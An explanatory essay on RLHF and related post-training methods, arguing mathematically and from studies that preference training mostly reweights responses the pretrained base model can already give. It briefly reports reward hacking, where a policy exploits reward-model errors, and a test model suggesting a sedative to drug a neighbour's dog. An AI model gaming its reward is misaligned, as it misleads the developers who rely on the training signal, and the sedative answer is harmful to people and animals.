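# Why RLHF depends on the pretrained base model, and what happens when that model is weak

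## What do pretraining and RLHF each do?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers usually train an assistant such as ChatGPT in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the network so that it answers requests the way people want. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a post-training method. People compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then makes the responses that the second model scores highly more likely. Lambert traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and notes that later recipes add more stages and data.

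### Tokens and the base model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the set of tokens it can use. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA, and Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* gives about 50,000 as a common size. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate a response, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a response whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01.

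Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability it gives to the token that came next in each document. It minimises the average of −log π(next token | preceding tokens), where π stands for the model's probabilities. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. The loss doesn't measure whether text is useful to a reader, so a model scores well by imitating the documents closely, including their mistakes.

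This phase produces a base model, which can respond to questions in ways a user wouldn't expect. In an example from the RLHF Book, Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It correctly named George W. Bush, but then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, also named Bush, but added only his dates in office and stopped. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* notes that a base model may also respond to a request by generating more questions. Sebastian Raschka attributes such behaviour to the variety of documents in the training data. They include tutorials, news articles, forum threads, debates, unfinished questions and quoted mistakes, and a model that fits all of them has no single way of responding to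 a user.

Pretraining has also taken most of the computing power. The RLHF Book reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, took 147,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Reinforcement learning's share has grown since.

### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. After SFT, a model responds to prompts with answers. But it has only had examples to imitate, and the examples don't show which of two acceptable answers is better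 or what makes an answer bad.

Human comparisons supply that information. Contractors ranked four to nine sampled responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Developers collect rankings because, as Hugging Face explains, people's absolute scores are noisy and hard to calibrate against one another.

A reward model then learns to turn a prompt and a response into a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links those numbers to people's choices. For responses A and B to the same prompt it states:

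P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(preferred response beats rejected response) over all the pairs. Those choices are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy.

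Reinforcement learning is the last step. The language model is now called the policy, meaning the rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. A program picks a prompt, the policy samples a response, and the reward model scores the finished text. An update algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that responses with better scores than expected become more probable and the others less so. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts for this step, with an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. The policy, rather than a person, writes every response that is rewarded or penalised, so the training mostly changes the probabilities of responses the model could already give. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning for games or robots traditionally starts from random behaviour, whereas RLHF starts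 from a pretrained model that already has many abilities.

The training pursues this objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy π samples, and E is the average over both. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses the policy samples. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. A sampled response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes log 10, about 2.3, to the average. The number β controls how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a large β keeps the policy near its starting point.

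Hugging Face warns that without this KL penalty, the model can start producing gibberish that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of responses that the reward model scores accurately, and keeps those responses varied.

People liked GPT-3's responses much more after it was trained with SFT and RLHF. OpenAI's contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. These comparisons don't separate the effect of SFT from that of RLHF, and they measure which responses people prefer rather than how hard a problem the model can solve.

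Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same objective by a shorter route. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can train the policy on the human comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. For each pair, the method measures how much more probable each response has become than it was under the reference model, and minimises

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

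where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The update raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. DPO is cheap: in *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of post-trained models, a DPO run took about 4 hours on one machine and a comparable PPO run about 28 hours on two, for similar average scores. Because the pairs stay fixed, though, a DPO run never tries out anything new.

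### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Much of the recent evidence on what reinforcement learning can add to a base model comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a close relative of RLHF that *Tulu 3* introduced under that name. RLVR keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a program. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one; for an instruction with a testable constraint, it checks whether the response meets the constraint. In the Tülu 3 runs, a correct response received a reward of 10 and an incorrect one received 0. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems.

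The rest of the loop is the same. In the general form described in *ReSyn* (2026), the model samples several answers to a question, a verifier marks each one, and the update makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used one algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for both kinds of reward. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, here 16, and gives each an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, with rewards of 1 and 0, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek-AI first used only rule-based rewards, then added reward models for helpfulness and safety in a later stage without changing the update rule. Findings about how far a model can improve by learning from its own samples under RLVR are therefore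 evidence about RLHF too.

This evidence is weaker where the source of the reward matters. A learned reward model has errors that a policy can exploit, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in that later stage, because it had found that more steps with them might lead to reward hacking. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* stresses that human preferences also drift, depend on context and have many dimensions, which the reward model reduces to one number. For these reasons, an RLHF run may go wrong well before it has made full use of the base model's capabilities.

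RLHF is easier than RLVR in another respect. A reward model can score a poor response above a terrible one, so the policy can improve before it has produced anything good, while a pass-or-fail check gives both responses zero. A request for advice also has many acceptable answers, whereas a math problem usually has one. So results on how often RLVR fails to find even one correct answer probably overstate the difficulty of ordinary preference training.

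RLVR can also start directly from the base model, without SFT, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. Its developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from the base model but did not limit how far it could go.

### Measuring what a model can reach: pass@k

When a program can check answers, researchers can also measure how many problems a model solves only some of the time. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied it to Codex, an OpenAI model further trained on public code with next-token prediction. On 164 programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The model could therefore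 solve many problems that it usually failed in a single sample.

Drawing k samples once and looking for a success gives an erratic estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of samples for each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all k-sized selections that contain no correct response. Suppose a model produces 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five samples from ten, and 56 of them avoid both correct ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

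Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@5 from the success rate of 0.2, as 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, is biased: averaged over many batches of samples, the result is too low. With their formula, one batch of n samples is also enough to estimate pass@k for every k up to n. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 correct samples out of 200 give a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 of about 0.94.

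Pass@k depends on how the samples are generated, including the temperature, a setting that spreads probability more evenly over tokens as it rises. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Pass@k also requires a clear line between correct and incorrect answers, which most RLHF prompts lack.

### What makes a base model weak

A base model can be weak because it is small or because it lacked relevant training data. With the same kind of code training, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of those programming problems on the first sample, while one with 12 billion solved 28.8%. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters but no special training on code solved none of them, even though it was forty times the size of the smaller Codex model.

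A model can also have enough parameters and the right documents but too little training on them, in which case more of the same pretraining should help.

The remaining kind of weakness, which is harder to spot, is that a large, fully trained model may put nearly all of its probability on a few wrong responses. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to be able to recognize the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. If almost every training document repeats a mistake, a model that closely imitates those documents will give the true answer very little probability, even if it has the information to produce it. A hundred samples may then all contain the same error.

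For RLHF, a base model is weak when it gives the desired responses negligible probability or lacks the skills needed to produce them. The same model can be strong on some prompts and weak on others. For example, Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 probability of passing the tests.

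## Why does preference training mostly reweight responses the model can already give?

The RLHF objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The policy that maximizes it multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the response's reward. A response with zero probability under the reference model therefore keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. In practice, sampling usually limits training sooner, because training can only reward responses that the policy samples.

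### The optimum of the penalised objective

Take a single prompt x, and suppose that the policy π could assign any probabilities at all to the possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive the best such policy by rewriting the objective. The reward and the penalty are both averages over responses that the policy samples, so they combine into one average:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

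Now define a policy π* by

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(x, y) and putting the result into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second term depends on the policy. That term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus and describes it as tilting the base policy by the reward.

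Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the reward model scores them 0, 2β and 100β. The factors exp(r/β) are then 1, about 7.4 and about 10^43. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.7, 2.22 and 0, and dividing by the sum gives new probabilities of 0.24, 0.76 and 0. The highest-scoring response stays at zero because any factor times zero is zero. A policy that gave it even a small probability would have an infinite KL penalty.

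The worst of the three still appears about a quarter of the time. A larger reward gap would make it rarer, but exp(r/β) is positive for every finite reward, so the optimum never removes a response. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the general result that if the reference policy gives every option some probability, the KL-penalised optimum does too.

Two responses with equal rewards also keep the probability ratio they had before preference training. If the reward model scores a formal and a casual answer the same, and the reference model gives the formal one nine times as often, the optimal policy does too. Pretraining and SFT therefore determine the relative frequency of responses that the reward model scores equally.

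### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given evidence. The reference model supplies the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. For example, if β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Evidence can make an improbable response probable, but a response with a prior probability of zero stays at zero. The equivalence is older than RLHF. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the same mathematics underlies variational inference, a general method for approximating posteriors.

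On this reading, the objective needs the KL penalty because without it the optimal policy puts all of its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it stays close to a target distribution rather than because it maximises reward.

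A finite penalty in the reward can't reduce a text's probability to 0, so developers who want to exclude something completely need a different kind of evidence. For a system that must never swear, Korbak and colleagues suggest a filter that sets the probability of any text with a swear word to 0 and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

The formula describes the policy that training moves toward, but a real run may stop well short of it. The ideal posterior may also be impossible to reproduce with any setting of the network's parameters. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the Bayesian result holds as training converges, and that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a chosen distance. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion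 to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also reweight responses without any training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model, scores them all and outputs the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that it outputs a response y, assuming that no two responses have the same reward:

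F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n sampling returns response y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the probability that a single sample from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. For the highest-scoring response, with reference probability p, this equals 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of drawing it at least once in n samples. Best-of-n therefore can't make any response more than n times as probable as it was under the reference model.

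Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers give as the exact value. If a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, because selection can at most output the better one every time. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9. The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long free-form answers, but it overestimates the divergence when a few short answers hold most of the probability.

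Beirami and colleagues point to several experiments in which the simple best-of-n method achieved at least as good a trade-off between win rate and KL divergence as KL-penalised reinforcement learning. In those experiments, choosing among the reference model's own responses was enough to match what training achieved at the same distance from the reference model.

### When the good response is rare

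The closed form makes it easy to calculate how much reward a rare response needs. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one with probability p under the reference model and a bad one with probability 1 − p, and the good one's reward is higher by Δ. The optimum multiplies the odds of the good response by exp(Δ/β), so its new probability p* satisfies

log[p*/(1 − p*)] = log[p/(1 − p)] + Δ/β

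For the good response to come up half the time, the reward gap Δ must equal β log[(1 − p)/p]. That is 6.9β if the response starts with a probability of 0.001 and 20.7β if it starts at one in a billion, so a response that is a million times rarer needs a reward gap only three times as large.

These gaps are not large for human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default in their DPO experiments, which makes the two gaps 0.69 and 2.07. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the good response 67% and 89% of the time, respectively. So if training always reached its optimum, a fairly clear preference could make a one-in-a-billion response common.

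But training uses sampled responses to estimate which direction to update the model's parameters, rather than computing the optimum from the formula. A response with probability p takes 1/p samples on average to appear.

| Starting probability of the good response | Reward gap needed to reach one half | Average samples to see it once | Chance that 8 samples include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2β | 10 | 57% |
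| 0.001 | 6.9β | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| One in a million | 13.8β | 1 million | 0.0008% |
| One in a billion | 20.7β | 1 billion | 0.0000008% |

The reward gap needed to make a rare response common grows with the logarithm of its rarity, but the number of samples needed to find it grows in proportion to its rarity. When all 8 samples are bad, they have the same low reward and provide no evidence that a better response exists. Larger groups help only a little. If good responses have a probability of 0.001, a group of 16, the size used in the DeepSeek-R1 runs, has a 1.6% chance of including one. A whole training run is more likely than a single group to include useful examples if the same good behaviour suits every prompt. One response to each of the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning would include about 31 good ones at a probability of 0.001, but almost certainly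 none at one in a billion.

Best-of-n needs a similar amount of sampling. To output the good response half the time, it must draw about 693 samples if the reference model produces that response with probability 0.001, and about 693 million if the probability is one in a billion. Yet a policy that outputs the good response half the time can have a KL divergence from the reference model of only 2.8 nats in the first case and 9.7 in the second. A policy with the good behaviour can therefore be fairly close to the reference model in KL divergence even when finding that behaviour by search would take too many samples to be practical.

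That is why a shortage of samples usually limits training before the KL penalty does. Drawing more samples always takes more computing power, while lowering β, the weight on the penalty, takes none. However, a policy that moves further from the reference model may exploit errors in the reward model. Some recent RLVR methods drop the KL penalty altogether, as Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. The closed-form expression for the optimal policy then no longer applies, but the policy still has to sample a correct answer before training can reward it.

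The optimum can matter too when the reward has a fixed scale. Under RLVR with rewards of 1 and 0, Δ is always 1, so at β = 0.1 the odds of success rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. That takes a success rate of 0.001 to 96%, but one in a billion only to about one in 45,000. Matrenok and colleagues study a different objective that rewards the policy for pass@k. It has the same form of solution, with β replaced by

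β_eff = β / [k(1 − p*)^(k−1)]

On a prompt where success remains rare, this weakens the penalty almost k-fold. In the one-in-a-billion case, setting k to 2 raises the optimal success rate from one in 45,000 to about 8%. However, if the reference model never succeeds, the optimum is still the reference model. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, training still has to sample that success.

### Preference pairs from other writers

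DPO seems to avoid the search for good responses, because it trains on fixed pairs and a person or a stronger model can write the good response instead of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues still prefer pairs sampled from the SFT model that serves as the reference. When that model isn't available, they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, which makes those responses more likely before DPO begins.

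DPO can fail to make a good response likely even when that response is in the data. The DPO loss depends only on how much the preferred response's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. If the rejected response becomes a hundred times less likely and the preferred one ten times less likely, the loss falls exactly as much as if the preferred one had become ten times more likely and the rejected one had not changed. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, a tendency for which *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair, which nobody has compared.

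Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in terms of coverage in *The Importance of Online Data*. A data source covers a policy if, for some constant C, no response is more than C times as likely under the policy as under the source. Global coverage means that one constant works for every possible policy, so the source must give every response some probability. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's guarantee requires global coverage, whereas RLHF with fresh samples and a bounded reward model needs only local coverage.

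Their proof uses three responses, of which the reference model gives only y₁ and y₂. All the training pairs come from the reference model, so y₃ never appears in them. Suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of y₁ and y₂ by just 0.01 each. With β = 0.1, both probabilities are then about 10% too small, and the missing 10% goes to y₃, which the reference model never gives and no one has judged. This makes the policy's KL divergence from the reference model infinite. In online RLHF, the policy would sample y₃ during training and incur the KL penalty. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the resulting policy's divergence can't exceed 2R′/β. DPO can thus produce responses that the reference model never gives, but the training data doesn't show which of these are good.

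Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain where the lost probability goes in a neural network. When people or other models write the pairs, the policy being trained probably gives both responses a low probability. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely token also lowers the probability of nearly every other token, and most of the freed probability moves to the token that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and they prove it for a simple classifier and find it in language models too. The effect is stronger when the model has most of its probability on a few tokens, as pretrained models usually do. Pairs sampled from the policy itself cause less squeezing, because the rejected response starts out more likely.

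The effect is especially harmful for a weak base model, whose most likely alternative may be another wrong answer. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO can raise the probability of undesirable responses that were still likely after SFT, even as it makes the preferred response more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-token answers. Even in this simple setting, the preferred answer became less likely. When the preferred and rejected answers were close in meaning, the probability often moved to tokens that meant the opposite.

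Sampling new responses during training partly fixes this problem. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to the DPO loss and calculated it on responses that the policy generates during training, which don't need labels. When they tested this on summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5%, and the KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. The win rate was still lower than PPO's, so the penalty doesn't explain all of online RLHF's advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

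### How far the argument holds

A language model gives every finite response a probability above zero. It converts its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities using softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, and an exponential is always positive. In principle, a large enough reward could therefore make any finite response common.

If the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, global coverage holds for DPO. But Song and colleagues' bound on DPO's error grows in proportion to the coverage constant C, which is at least a billion if the reference model gives any response a probability of one in a billion. Reinforcement learning would still need about a billion samples for that response to appear. A weak base model is therefore hard to improve because good responses are rare, even though none are impossible.

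A more serious objection is that the closed form treats every response as a separate entry in a list, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability it gives to 4 when shown a similar-looking 9. In a language model, training on one response also slightly raises the probability of similar responses, including some that no one has sampled.

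Song and colleagues tested whether preference training can make the best response more likely when that response is missing from the training data. They described 100 artificial responses by 16 shared features and trained on 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the best response more likely, even as the preferred responses in the data became less likely. When they repeated the DPO experiment with 500 responses that had no features in common, probability still moved to responses outside the data, but without favouring the good ones. Training can therefore make a response more likely without ever sampling it, if it shares features with responses that training has rewarded. The experiment used simple linear models, so it doesn't show how often this happens in language models.

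Shared parameters also let many small changes add up. In the summarisation experiment, a KL divergence of 69 means that a typical summary was about 10³⁰ times as likely under the DPO policy as under the reference model. Over 53 tokens, the maximum summary length, an average increase of roughly fourfold per token is enough to produce that ratio. Any particular long text is extremely improbable. The search depends instead on the combined probability of all the acceptable responses, which may be quite high even when each one is very rare. "Reweighting" therefore describes what happens to kinds of response better than what happens to particular texts.

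Repeated updates have a limited effect if the reference model stays fixed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of RLVR with an unreliable checker, finds that any KL penalty makes the success rate settle between 0 and 1. But developers can train in stages by repeatedly updating the reference model, as DeepSeek-AI did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If each stage reached its optimum, the factors would multiply, and m stages would have the same effect as one stage with β divided by m. With pass-or-fail rewards and β = 0.1, a success rate of one in a billion would rise to one in 45,000 after one stage, 33% after two and over 99.9% after three.

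Even so, the first stage can't begin until the policy has sampled a success. Training in stages shortens that search only if the reward gives credit for partial progress. Suppose a good response needs three independent improvements, each of which appears in one sample out of a thousand, so that all three appear together in one out of a billion. If a reward model scores a response higher for each improvement, training can make the first one common, then the second, then the third. This takes about 3,000 samples, plus those needed to reinforce each step. A pass-or-fail check that requires all three gives no credit for one or two, so the policy would need about a billion samples to find its first success.

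## How much of an aligned model's behaviour was already in the base model?

If preference training mostly reweights responses, most of an aligned model's behaviour should already be present in its base model. Here, as in the studies below, "aligned" means trained with SFT, RLHF or both. Researchers have found much of the style and factual content of an assistant's answers in the base model, but less of the multi-step reasoning. Most of the evidence concerns SFT alone or SFT and RLHF together, so RLHF's own contribution is hard to isolate.

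### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. The hypothesis implies that a strong base model needs only a small set of examples to become a good assistant.

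"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested that implication on Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories. The researchers wrote another 200 in the tone of a helpful assistant and took the last 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%.

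LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which has the same base model but 52,000 training examples. This comparison is more informative than the one with DaVinci003, which differs from LIMA in its pretraining as well as its post-training, so its lower score doesn't show that RLHF adds little. In further tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to sixteen times as many examples from the same source brought no improvement. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 multi-turn conversations to the training set, which had contained none, the share of excellent replies in multi-turn chats rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They take this as a sign that the ability to converse came from pretraining, since 30 examples are very few to learn it from.

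*MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critique posted to an online forum, calls this evidence thin. The 43% against GPT-4 includes ties; LIMA won outright in 18% of cases and lost in 57%. The critique estimates that, without ties, people would prefer LIMA to GPT-4 29% of the time and to DaVinci003 54% of the time. Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks. They tested safety on only 30 prompts, most of which they had written themselves, and tested no other model on them. LIMA responded safely to 80% of those prompts, and to 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It recommended a sedative to a user who wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog.

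Commenters on the critique replied that human ratings can be more informative than benchmarks, whose answers may have leaked into training data. One also objected that eliminating bad responses was never part of the hypothesis. That is fair, but a model's ability to refuse doesn't mean it will do so reliably.

The gap exists because the hypothesis combines three claims: that the base model has the knowledge a good response needs, that a suitable prompt or a little training can draw the behaviour out, and that the model already behaves that way fairly often when someone makes an ordinary request. RLHF depends on how often it does. LIMA is evidence that a little SFT can draw out an assistant's behaviour on many kinds of request, but it didn't measure how often LLaMA-65B behaved like an assistant beforehand.

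*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability that pretraining never supplied. It starts from a case in which SFT on 1,000 samples brought a model's reasoning up to the level of o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model. That case suggests that the skill was easy to elicit in one strong model, but it doesn't show what longer training would do for a model that lacked the skill.

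### Comparing two models token by token

A more direct test is to compare an aligned model's predictions with those of its base model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the aligned model answer a prompt, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked where the aligned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

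The comparison used 1,000 prompts with Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and then RLHF. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Two other pairs, in which the aligned model had only had SFT, showed similarly few shifted positions.

The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot". Tokens that carried facts rarely shifted. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model's top-ranked tokens already included the name "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's tokens ranked on average among the base model's top five.

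This is good evidence that the base model has the knowledge, but much weaker evidence of how often it would give such an answer, because the method supplies the aligned model's own words before the base model predicts each new token. The base model fluently completes an answer that opens with "Thank you for asking! The", but it may seldom write that opening on its own.

Two models can agree at 92% of positions when the preceding words are supplied, yet almost never write the same text on their own. A rough calculation shows why. A 300-token answer with 7.8% of its tokens shifted has about 23 shifted tokens. Each ranks fourth or lower in the base model's predictions, so its probability is at most one quarter. Even if the base model matched every other token, its chance of choosing all 23 would be at most 0.25²³, or about one in 70 trillion. The chance of a good answer is far higher, because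 many other wordings would serve a user just as well.

Counting positions also gives every token equal weight, even though the word "cannot" may decide whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and a single digit decides whether a sum is right. Changes are similarly concentrated in RLVR. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The next-token probabilities barely changed at over 83% of positions with a training recipe called DAPO, and at over 98% with one called SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so a KL penalty can't explain why its changes were so concentrated.

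### Prompting instead of training

If alignment mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style should have much the same effect on a base model. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL, which describes a helpful and responsible assistant and gives three example answers. It is 1,011 tokens long. They tested it on 1,000 requests, and OpenAI models graded each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety.

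| Base model | Plain prompt | URIAL prompt | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

The URIAL prompt did slightly better than training for the two stronger base models and slightly worse for the weakest, Llama-2-7B. In one case, SFT seemed to have hidden a fact. With the prompt, the Mistral base model correctly answered that Facebook had changed its company name, while the SFT version answered that it hadn't. Lin and colleagues still expect that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may need training.

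With examples in its prompt, the base model Llama-2-7B could handle harmful requests almost as safely as its aligned version, but it rarely did so without them. Its safety score was 1.57 with a plain prompt, 4.29 with URIAL's three examples and 4.97 with eight, compared with 5.00 for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested how closely a prompted base model could match a chat model in content as well as quality. They argue that a model can reasonably be said to have a capacity if a prompt can consistently evoke it. They put 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. To measure the similarity of two answers, they divided the number of word stems the answers shared by the number of distinct stems across both. By this measure, with the best prompts,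 the Llama 2 base model's answers were nearly as similar to the chat model's as two chat answers to the same question were to each other. On the controversial questions, the average similarity was 0.31 between base and chat answers and 0.36 between two chat answers. On the open-ended questions, the averages were 0.33 and 0.34.

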